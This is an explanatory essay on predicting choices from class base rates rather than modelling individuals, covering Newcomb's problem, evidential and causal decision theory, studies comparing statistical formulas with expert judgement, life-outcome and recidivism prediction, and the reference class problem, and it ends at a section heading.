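# Predicting agents from statistics about their class, without modelling the individual

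## Predicting a choice without modelling the chooser

Class-based prediction means forecasting what someone will do from how often similar people have done it, without modelling how that person thinks. A car insurer, for example, may know little about an applicant beyond their age and driving record. It doesn't know whether they text at the wheel, but it can still set prices that are roughly right over thousands of customers, because it has records of other drivers of the same age and history.

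As a made-up example, suppose the insurer groups its customers by features it can observe. One group has 1,000 drivers under 25 with an accident on their record, and 150 of them made a claim last year. Another has 1,000 drivers over 40 with a clean record, and 50 of them did. Each group is a class (some authors write "category"), and the share of a class that does the thing in question is its base rate, here 15% for the younger drivers and 5% for the older ones. The insurer charges everyone in the younger class $1,500 and everyone in the older class $500.

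Price and claims are now correlated. Of the 200 people who claimed, 150 had paid the high price, so learning that a customer claimed raises the probability that they paid it from 50% to 75%. But if the customer is already known to be in the younger class, the claim adds no evidence about the price, because everyone in that class paid $1,500. The class *screens off* the price from the claim, meaning that, given the class, neither is evidence about the other.

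A predictor is whoever or whatever forecasts a choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Instead of relying on statistics about the agent's class, a predictor could use simulation-based prediction, which reproduces the agent's own reasoning to see what choice it leads to. For most purposes, the difference between the two methods is a technical one about which gives better forecasts. It becomes philosophical when the agent knows about the forecast and stands to gain or lose a great deal by it, as in the standard case, Newcomb's problem.

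### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and that the predictor is usually right, but does not know what it forecast. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes now.

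| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, illustrate it with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. An agent who takes one box has a 90% chance of getting the million, for an expected $900,000. An agent who takes both has a 10% chance of $1,001,000 and a 90% chance of $1,000, for an expected $101,000, so one-boxing looks far better.

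The argument for two-boxing is that the million is already either in the opaque box or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. If the million is there, the agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, the agent gets $1,000 instead of nothing.

Each argument has a general theory of choice behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by the outcomes to expect given that the agent does it, while causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses both in statistical notation, where *A* is the act and *U* is utility, a measure of how well things turn out. Under EDT, the agent picks the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility among agents who do *a*. Under CDT, the agent picks the act with the highest E(*U*(*a*)), the average utility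 if an outside intervention made agents do *a* without changing anything causally prior to the act. In both cases the agent uses its own model of the world, which may be wrong.

In the insurance example, customers who claimed had paid $1,250 on average, and those who did not had paid about $970. But forcing a customer to file a claim would not change what they had already paid. The opaque box in Newcomb's problem is like the price, because a predictor also fixed its contents beforehand based on a forecast.

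People tend to find one answer to the problem obvious, but they disagree about which, and the disagreement has lasted. Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, included Nozick's comments on the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. Eighty-nine of them would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some form of cheating, and four maintained that such a predictor could not exist. Readers who write to a magazine are not a random sample, so the ratio means little.

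Nozick sided with the two-boxers and defended them with a story about inheritance. A man knows that his father was either S, who died young of a genetic disease, or T, who did not carry the gene. The gene also produces a tendency towards scholarly life. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because he reasons that choosing academia would be a sign that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice of career is evidence about who the father was but has no effect on it. Nozick cautioned that whatever makes the baseball case easy and Newcomb's case hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, and he held that anyone who offers such a parallel should explain why the hard case is less clear.

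In one of the letters, the economist William Bamberger wrote that one-boxers compute the average winnings of people who take one box and of people who take two, when they should compare what a given individual would get from each choice. Nozick replied that this only restates the difficulty, because the dispute is about which probabilities a given individual should use. An average describes a class, but it is less clear whether a member of that class should rely on it when choosing.

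### What each method needs, and where it fails

Nozick's predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of human psychology, or it might be God. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) thinks the long stalemate over Newcomb's problem comes from this vagueness about how the predictor works, and he describes in detail how one could predict people's choices.

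A class-based predictor needs features it can observe in a new person and a record of how people with those features chose. One of Neal's example classes consists of people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Those four features and their opposites give 16 classes. The features need not cause the choice. Height probably has little influence on how anyone thinks about boxes, but it is a clue to a person's sex, and sex might be correlated with the choice. The result is a base rate that is the same for every member of the class, and the predictor then needs a rule for turning that rate into a forecast.

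The method does badly when a class is so broad that it contains many one-boxers and many two-boxers. Narrowing the classes helps as long as there are enough data for each one. Twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million classes, and Neal estimates that a predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to get a good count for each. It would need far fewer if it assumed that the features combine in some simple way, but that assumption will be at best roughly true. A person who is unusual in a respect that the features do not record will also get a forecast suited to people they do not much resemble, and more data on the same features will not fix that.

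A simulation-based predictor needs a very detailed measurement of one person's brain and of the room they will sit in, and a computer that can run the person's deliberation faster than the person does. It needs no records of other people. The simulated person then chooses for the reasons that would move the real one. Small errors can change the result, because a decision can depend on whether some memory surfaces or a pencil breaks halfway through a calculation. Quantum physics rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing the original, so a perfect simulation of a person seems impossible even in principle. Whether a coarser one would be good enough is an empirical question that nobody can answer at present. Neal guesses that it would work for many people, but that for some the simulated person would quite often choose differently from the real one.

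### How accurate the predictor must be

Nozick's 1969 essay supposes a predictor that is almost always right, and he thought this accuracy was essential. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. If he was right, class-based prediction has little to do with Newcomb's problem, since predictions based on people's height and schooling will never be nearly certain.

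Neal thinks Nozick misjudged how people would behave, and that many would still take one box if the predictor were only 60% accurate. Later writers have mostly settled on something like 90%, and the evidential argument requires much less (on a simple calculation, it favours one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%). The problem seems better read as not requiring near-perfect accuracy. Nozick's remark was a guess about other people's intuitions, and the evidential calculation has no step that holds at 99% but fails at 80%. High accuracy is still useful because it makes it harder for agents to believe that they are the exception.

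Newcomb's problem seems less far-fetched if the predictor only has to be fairly good. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has written that no real person has ever faced it or ever will. Neal responds with a way to stage it using present technology, given someone with "ample funds and flexible ethical principles". The predictor first recruits a large sample of people from each class and uses faked testimonials to convince them that they are facing a predictor of some stated accuracy. It then records what they do with the boxes. If the resulting base rates would not support the stated accuracy, it recruits a new sample and claims a lower accuracy, repeating this until the base rates support the claim. After that, it can run the problem honestly, or nearly so.

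Nobody has done this, and Neal does not expect anybody to. The nearest thing to a trial is an experiment that the psychologists Shafir and Tversky reported in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program, which did not exist, had studied their answers to earlier questions and predicted their choice in a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem. Of the 40, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using data from the same 40 people, so it would likely be less accurate for others. Still, a few dozen answers to other questions seem to carry some information about who will take one box.

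### Why the method matters

An agent who hears only that "the predictor is right 90% of the time" doesn't learn whether its choice influences the prediction, which CDT needs to know. Schmidtz and Wright say that if all they knew was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, they would take one box, because they could not rule out that the choice somehow influences the prediction. If they were sure it had no influence, they would take both.

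A class-based predictor makes its forecast from what other people did, so the agent's present deliberation clearly plays no part in it. Shafir and Tversky thought that nobody has a reason to leave the $1,000 behind when the predictor works from a database, and Neal argues at length for the same verdict. But if the predictor instead runs a simulation detailed enough to be conscious, as Neal assumes it would be, an agent thinking about the boxes cannot tell whether they are the person or the simulated copy, and the copy's decision does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal calculates that even CDT then recommends one-boxing, provided that the copy cares what happens to the original. CDT could therefore recommend opposite choices against two predictors with the same record.

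EDT is also sensitive to the method, but for a different reason. It doesn't consider causes as such, but it does require the agent to use everything they know. An agent who knew their own class and the predictor's forecast for it would be like someone who knows that the customer is under 25 with an accident on record, so their own choice would give them no further evidence about what is in the box.

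### Forecasts from earlier runs of an AI model

Neal discusses AI systems only briefly, because he regards predicting them as a separate problem from predicting humans. Engineers design digital computers so that their state can be copied exactly, so a predictor could run a duplicate of an AI agent in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine and learn its choice in advance. He does not assume that the right decision for an AI would be the same as for a human.

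A more ordinary case falls somewhere between his two methods. Suppose a company wants to predict which option an AI agent will choose, and it has logs of 1,000 earlier runs of the same model (a run being one execution of the model on one input). The model chose the same option in 900 of them, so the company forecasts that it will do so again and plans accordingly. Like the car insurer, the company is relying on a base rate, and nobody there needs to understand why the model chose as it did. But runs of one model have much more in common than drivers under 25 do. They share all of their learned parameters and perhaps most of their input, so the tally starts to resemble a crude simulation repeated 1,000 times.

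Suppose the next agent knows about the logs and knows that the company has already acted on its forecast. The agent cannot change the earlier runs, but its choice may be good evidence of how they went, and so of what the company forecast. Does that give the agent a reason to choose differently than it would have if there had been no forecast?

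## Why statistical formulas predict people at least as well as experts do

How much weight an agent should give a forecast depends partly on how often forecasts of that kind are right. Researchers have been measuring the accuracy of forecasts about people for about a century, mostly by comparing a formula's predictions with those of experts who had studied the same cases. The formula usually does as well as the experts or somewhat better, even though it doesn't model how anyone thinks.

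Psychologists call the formula's method actuarial or mechanical prediction. It combines the data about a person by a fixed rule or table. In clinical prediction, someone combines the data in their head. Psychologists use the word "clinical" even when the person making the prediction is a dean of admissions or a bank's loan officer.

### Building a formula

Suppose a language school wants to forecast which new students will finish a one-year evening course. It has records of 400 earlier students and picks three yes-or-no features: whether the student had finished a course before, whether they lived within half an hour of the school, and whether they paid the whole fee in advance. The school gives two points for the first feature, which looks the most informative, and one point for each of the others. Every student has a score from 0 to 4, and the school looks up how many of the earlier students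 with each score finished.

| Score | Students | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 3 | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| 4 | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Each score defines a class, and the last column gives its base rate. To turn the rates into forecasts, the school needs a cut-off. If it forecasts that everyone with two or more points will finish and everyone else will drop out, it is right about 281 of the 400 students, or 70%. If it forecasts that everyone will finish, it is right about only 205, or 51%. A school that wants to offer extra help to likely dropouts might prefer a cut-off of three points. It would then be right about slightly fewer students (271), but would identify 163 of the 195 dropouts, compared with 118 using the two-point cut-off.

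The school doesn't need to know why anyone drops out. Two students with a score of 2 get the same forecast even if they have little else in common. One might have finished an earlier course but live far away and pay monthly, while the other is a beginner who lives next door and paid in advance.

The 70% is somewhat inflated, because the school chose its weights and cut-off using the same students it then scored. Shafir and Tversky's rule for spotting one-boxers had the same weakness. A fairer test would use people whose records weren't used to build the formula.

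### The first comparisons

The sociologist Ernest Burgess built a formula of this kind for the Illinois parole board in 1928. It scored each prisoner on 21 facts, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, with one point for each favourable fact. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with 16 or more points offended again, while 19 of the 25 with fewer than five did.

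Recht reports that two prison psychiatrists had also judged the men. Their predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, and their predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's tally, with a cut-off of ten points, was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% of the time when it predicted a violation. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count three psychiatrists and put them slightly ahead of the tally in predicting success but far behind it in predicting failure. Whichever account is right, the psychiatrists left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a forecast for every man.

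In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked more generally whether experts or formulas forecast better when both have the same data and there are only a few possible outcomes. Researchers had published about 20 relevant studies by then. Meehl scored one of them for the experts, but it later turned out to contain a statistical error. If that study is counted as a tie, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them.

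In one of the 20 studies, from 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, other test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about the student's hobbies and home life. They also interviewed each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but they did worse for men, where the equation explained an extra 8% of the variance in grades.

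Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy found a much bigger gap. She scored schizophrenic patients on 30 items, from how long the psychosis had lasted to whether the patient's character was more "anal" or "oral", and added up the ratings using weights she had chosen by judgement from earlier research. Her scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

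Meehl distinguished the kind of data from the way of combining them. The distinction matters for Wittman's scale because many of its items were psychiatrists' impressions. A formula can use an expert's opinion about a patient as one more feature, so the comparison is only about whether the expert or the formula should combine the data.

### What the larger reviews found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared statistical formulas with experts. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did in 6% to 16%.

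One end of those ranges reflects the count in Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same project. The formula won in 64 studies, the experts won in eight, and the other 64 were roughly even. A win required a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The experts' experience and training made little difference to the result. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less.

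*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covers 67 studies from a 56-year period, all of mental health practitioners. In the most stringent group of studies, which supplied 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. According to Recht, 52% of those comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the practitioner.

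*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and college admissions. It measured accuracy by the correlation between forecast and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
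| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations, and many saw more information about the applicants than the formula used. The size of the formula's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for weights that fit one sample too closely, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it did not reverse. The experts' figure in the last row also comes from only 161 students.

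The formulas predict job performance better than the experts do, but neither predicts it very well. Even the formulas' correlation of 0.44 leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained (0.44 squared is 0.19).

Much of this work comes from people who were already convinced that formulas do at least as well as experts. Grove and Meehl openly advocate for formulas, and they and Nathan Kuncel all worked at the University of Minnesota. But the mental health review came from a team elsewhere and reached a similar result. Grove and Meehl also say that many of the investigators, including Meehl in 1959, had hoped to find that experts predicted better. The age of the evidence is a more serious limitation. Kuncel and colleagues ended their search in 2008, and Recht, writing in 2025, still cites the reviews of 2000 and 2006 as the later evidence.

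### Why average scores favour a rule

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Recht argues that once everyone agrees to judge forecasters by their average score, statistical rules do best almost by definition.

Take the 90 language students who scored 3, of whom 70% finished. Suppose that a forecaster gives each of them the same probability *p* of finishing and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between *p* and the result, where finishing counts as 1 and dropping out as 0. If a share *q* of the class finishes, the average penalty is

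*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasting 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, while a more confident forecast of 0.9 costs 0.25. Recht shows that the same reasoning works for other ways of scoring. The best forecast for a class always depends only on the base rate and the scoring rule, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about the students cannot beat it by thinking harder.

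The proof applies only if the forecaster knows just the three features and so has to treat the 90 students alike. A teacher who has talked to them might be able to tell some of the 63 who finished from the 27 who didn't. The proof also takes the base rate as known, whereas the school has to estimate it from earlier students. This is why the proof shows that nobody can beat the right rate using the same data, but doesn't explain why experts with extra data so rarely predict better.

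### Inconsistent judges

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a result that helps explain the formulas' success. He used the ratings of 29 clinicians who had judged, from patients' scores on a personality questionnaire, whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the scores. He fitted the equations without using the patients' actual diagnoses, yet each equation predicted those diagnoses better than the clinician it was modelled on.

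Such an equation keeps a clinician's average weights, good or bad, and discards the variation around them. A clinician may rely on one scale when reading a profile one day and on another when reading a similar profile on a different day. This variation must have been mostly noise, because discarding it improved the forecasts. If it had reflected insight into particular patients, discarding it would have made the forecasts worse. The improvement was small, but Grove and Meehl note that 15 studies have replicated it.

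Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use an equation that separates a judge's consistency from the judge's knowledge. If *r* is the correlation between someone's judgements and the outcomes, then

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the available features. *G* measures how closely the judge's average weighting agrees with that formula, and *R*ₛ measures how consistently the judge applies that weighting. *C* measures whatever the judge knows that a linear formula misses. A model of the judge applies the weighting with perfect consistency but leaves out this extra knowledge, so its accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ.

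If *R*ₑ is 0.6, *G* is 0.8 and *R*ₛ is 0.75, the model of the judge has a correlation of 0.48 with the outcome, while a judge without extra knowledge has a correlation of only 0.36. The judge would need a *C* of about 0.23 to match the model. Kuncel and colleagues, citing a 2008 review by Karelaia and Hogarth, report that *C* is typically zero or very small.

Kaufmann and Wittmann gathered 35 studies and found that linear models of judges predicted better than the judges themselves on average, but results varied widely. When 98 graduate students in psychology predicted other students' grades, their models' predictions had a correlation with the actual grades that was 0.17 higher than their own. When clinicians estimated people's IQ from their responses to Rorschach inkblots, the clinicians outperformed their models by about the same margin. Some judges apparently use knowledge that a linear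 formula doesn't capture. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the field or the judge's expertise explains when judges outperform their models.

Judges also tend to give too much weight to whatever stands out. Kuncel and colleagues name this and inconsistency as likely reasons for the experts' lower accuracy. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews, which are full of memorable details. That fits the explanation, although it doesn't show which details the experts relied on.

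An expert who tries to make up for all this by understanding the particular person, for example by working out what drives a parolee and how he will react to life outside, is doing something like a rough, informal version of simulation-based prediction. Grove and Meehl argue that this requires a fairly complete theory of behaviour, access to its variables and instruments that measure them accurately, and they think no social science has any of the three. The expert would also have to guess what work the parolee will find and whom he will meet. A base rate already reflects the influence of such events on earlier parolees because it is calculated from their outcomes.

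### How crude the weights can be

If consistency explains much of the formulas' accuracy, the exact weights should not matter very much. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that they don't. He studied what he called improper linear models, which add up relevant features using weights that nobody has optimised for the task. The simplest give every feature the same weight, as Burgess's tally did.

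In a 1965 study, Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback on their accuracy over 861 trials. They were still far less accurate than a formula that combined four variables with equal weights. Dawes's 1971 study of graduate admissions used a formula with fitted weights, but only a few features, namely applicants' test scores, academic record and undergraduate college. Kuncel and colleagues give its correlation with later performance as 0.40, against 0.19 for the admissions committee, though the committee's figure is based on only 23 students.

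The language school example shows why equal weights lose so little accuracy. Suppose the school gives each of its three features one point, instead of two for the first and one for each of the others. If the features are unrelated and vary equally, the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.94. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.97. The two scores rank students in nearly the same order, so they lead to mostly the same forecasts. The direction of each weight matters much more, because a school that took points away for having finished an earlier course would forecast badly.

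Dawes and Corrigan reported in 1974 that even randomly chosen weights did about as well as models of judges. Grove and Meehl think this makes Goldberg's 1970 result less interesting than it seems. His equations may have done well just because they added up relevant features the same way each time, in which case the clinicians' own weights contributed little. Better weights still help somewhat, since formulas with fitted weights did best in the 136 studies and unweighted sums did less well.

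These findings also suggest a way to avoid the enormous sample that Neal estimates a predictor would need to count choices in every class that 20 yes-or-no features produce. A predictor that adds up points for each feature needs only 20 weights. It ignores cases where one feature changes the meaning of another, but this seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Grove and Meehl report that, once they set aside one unusually large study, formulas that allow for such combinations improved the hit rate by only about two percentage points. Where there are few records, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from published research or from the pooled opinion of several experts.

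### Objections from the experts

Most practitioners were unconvinced, and Grove and Meehl answer 17 of their objections. One objection is that researchers have tested too few kinds of tasks. Grove and Meehl reply by listing cancer recovery, parole violations, air crew training, kinds of jaundice, business failures and football games, and they ask anyone who thinks experts do better in some other field to name it and run the comparison.

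This answers the complaint about subject matter, but all the comparisons still concern questions with a short list of possible answers, and researchers score those answers by their average accuracy. Recht stresses that Meehl never wanted to do away with clinicians and thought their expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. This restriction matters a great deal for a hospital but much less for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor only has to forecast which of two options someone will choose.

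In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula had and more, contrary to another criticism, that the studies deprived experts of information they normally use. Sarbin's counsellors, for example, met the students. The criticism applies better to some of the studies of judges' models. Many of the judges whom Kaufmann and Wittmann count worked from paper profiles, which gave them the same information as the formula, but doctors don't normally assess patients that way.

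Showing experts their mistakes, another suggested way for them to beat the formula, has had mixed results. Grove and Meehl conclude that, where such feedback helps, it brings the weaker judges closer to the better ones without taking the better ones past the formula. They add that a statistician could use the same feedback to improve the formula.

The experts did about as well as the formula in nearly half of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl would award these ties to the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The savings are a good reason for a hospital to prefer the formula, but they don't make it more accurate, so "at least as well" is a better summary of the evidence than "better". Even so, if experts who think about each person individually do no better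 than a sum of points, a predictor can evidently do without that kind of understanding and lose little accuracy.

The eight studies in which experts predicted better than formulas had no field or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the experts' extra information. Chance is a plausible explanation because some studies in this literature are very small. In one that Kuncel and colleagues include, faculty ratings of 38 students correlated at 0.74 with later achievement, against 0.54 for the formula, a gap that can easily arise by chance in a sample of that size. Experts may still do better when they know a rare, decisive fact that the formula omits, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home.

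Finally, formulas go out of date as people and circumstances change. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no general finding about how quickly this happens, and they pointed out that change will also mislead experts, who learned from past cases too. Recht, who has later research to draw on, is more worried, and writes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy in practice. Technology companies constantly retrain theirs, he notes, whereas medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years. A predictor that relies on a record of past choices therefore has to keep checking its forecasts against recent choices.

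## What class data cannot tell about one individual

A base rate can describe a class accurately and still give a poor forecast for each of its members. Suppose that 1,000 agents choose independently between A and B, each choosing A with probability 0.6. On average 600 of them choose A, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15.5, so the total falls between about 570 and 630 in 95% of cases. That is accurate enough for a shop deciding how many As to stock. But someone forecasting each agent's choice can do no better than to forecast A every time, which will be wrong for about 400 of them.

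Adding more agents improves only the forecast for the group. With 100,000 agents, the share choosing A will usually be within 0.3 percentage points of 60%, but the forecast for any one agent will still be right 60% of the time.

The total is this predictable only if the agents choose independently. A rumour they have all heard about the predictor may push them in the same direction, so that their deviations no longer cancel out. A correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' choices raises the standard deviation of the total from about 15 to about 156. If all 1,000 always choose alike, the total is either 0 or 1,000 and is as hard to forecast as a single choice.

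### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Better data and methods might raise the 60%, though for some outcomes researchers have tried very hard and gained little. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams built models using a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams used data from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored the models on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

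The best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. For grades, the teams had 12,942 features and 2,121 children to learn from. The organisers scored models by *R*², which is 0 for a model that predicts the average grade for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best score was 0.19, which means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than from guessing the average every time. Hiring formulas also explain roughly 19% of the variation in job performance.

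The size of the errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on their technique, which suggests that the data was the main limit. Age at death can be even harder to predict. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best of several algorithms predicted it from social and demographic features with an *R*² of 0.013. Most of the algorithm's predictions were between 76 and 82, so it barely distinguished people who died early from those who lived long.

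Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why the grades had been so hard to predict. They interviewed 73 people and deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

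expected squared error = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E(*Y* | *X*))²]

Here *X* is all the data the model uses about a child, *Y* is the child's actual grade and *f*(*X*) is the predicted grade. The first term, irreducible error, is the variation in grades among children who look identical in the data. The second, learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average grade of such children.

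The interviews revealed several likely sources of irreducible error. One boy, Charles, attended an online school and, during the only term that counted towards his measured grades, worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 (on a scale from 1 to 4), but he got 1.75. Lola, whose mother was involved in illegal activities, did better than predicted. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, which no survey question covered. Hennessey's survey recorded that she was "not very close" to her mother, but this was the lowest of four answers and covered both coolness and physical fights.

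Such stories are easy to find after the fact, and they don't prove that the basement or the neighbour made the difference. Lundberg and colleagues kept the main interviewer from knowing each child's grades. This reduces the risk of leading questions, but hindsight may still have shaped the families' accounts. They also found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

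Data on more children would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Recording more features of each child would reduce irreducible error, but each added feature splits the children into smaller groups, which makes the group averages harder to learn. With 1,000 yes-or-no features, even a model that only includes interactions between pairs of features has 500,500 parameters to estimate.

Lundberg and colleagues studied only one life outcome, but they expect poor predictions to be normal for others too. They say the likely exceptions are outcomes that can be predicted well from their own past values, and predictions over very short periods. Both may apply to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor could use earlier choices about boxes and need only look ahead an hour or so. An *R*² of 0.19 for predicting grades six years ahead doesn't show that such a predictor would do badly.

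### Predicting who will reoffend

Courts use risk scores to forecast whether a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared a commercial score called COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, with five facts such as age and number of earlier offences. The participants correctly predicted whether someone would reoffend within two years 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Combining the participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*. A formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which has 137 features according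 to Dressel and Farid.

This seems to conflict with the meta-analyses, in which formulas did at least as well as experts and often better. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, thought the design had helped the participants. It gave them only the most useful facts and told them after every answer whether they had been right, which a judge rarely learns. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of data, and gave feedback to only some of the participants. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for two of the sets, both from Broward County, Florida. The last row is calculated from the base rates.

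| | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants with feedback (last 10 answers) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' own formula | 68% | 89% |
| Forecasting "no rearrest" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces the earlier result. In the second, participants without feedback did very badly because they overestimated the risk, even though the experimenters had repeatedly told them the base rate. The two formulas' 89% isn't impressive either, because predicting that nobody will be rearrested for violence is right just as often.

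Ranking people by risk is a fairer test of a forecaster when the outcome is rare. In one of the other sets, 9% of offenders returned to prison. Participants rated these offenders without feedback, using longer descriptions that added facts about work, education and drug use. The half they rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. The riskiest half contained 74% when offenders were ranked by an existing risk score, the LSI-R, and 80% when they were ranked by Lin and colleagues' formula.

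The participants were not judges, so the experiments can't show how well judges would do. The results do suggest that formulas keep their advantage when there is more information to combine and no feedback to learn from. For individual defendants, the best forecast of any rearrest in the first set was still wrong about one time in three.

### Which class to use

A person belongs to many classes at once, and these often have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of an event can change with how one classifies the event, as Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007).

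The car insurer from the first example might have a customer who is under 25 with an accident on her record, lives in a village and drives a van for a living. Suppose that its records show the following:

| Class | Drivers | Claimed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 with an accident | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 13–17% |
| The same, and lives in a village | 200 | 18 | 9% | 6–14% |
| The same, and drives a van for work | 12 | 3 | 25% | 9–53% |

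These rates don't contradict each other, because each is the probability of a claim given a different description. But the insurer has to charge her one price. The drivers in the last class resemble her most, but there are so few of them that their true rate could be anywhere from below the first class's rate to more than three times it. The first class's rate is precise, but many of its drivers are quite unlike her.

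Using the narrowest class that has enough data is a natural rule, but it doesn't always determine which rate to apply to an individual. An insurer might have plenty of data on young villagers and on young van drivers, with very different claim rates, and almost none on people who are both.

Hájek argues that the problem affects more than frequency definitions of probability. It also affects other accounts, including versions of the view that a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who treats the 15% and the 9% only as evidence for a belief about this customer still has to decide how much weight to give each.

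A predictor can sort people into classes in several ways, test each way on records it has set aside, and keep the one that forecasts best. This shows which classes work well on average, but it doesn't establish that the resulting rate is the only right one for a particular person.

### Whether a group rate applies to one person

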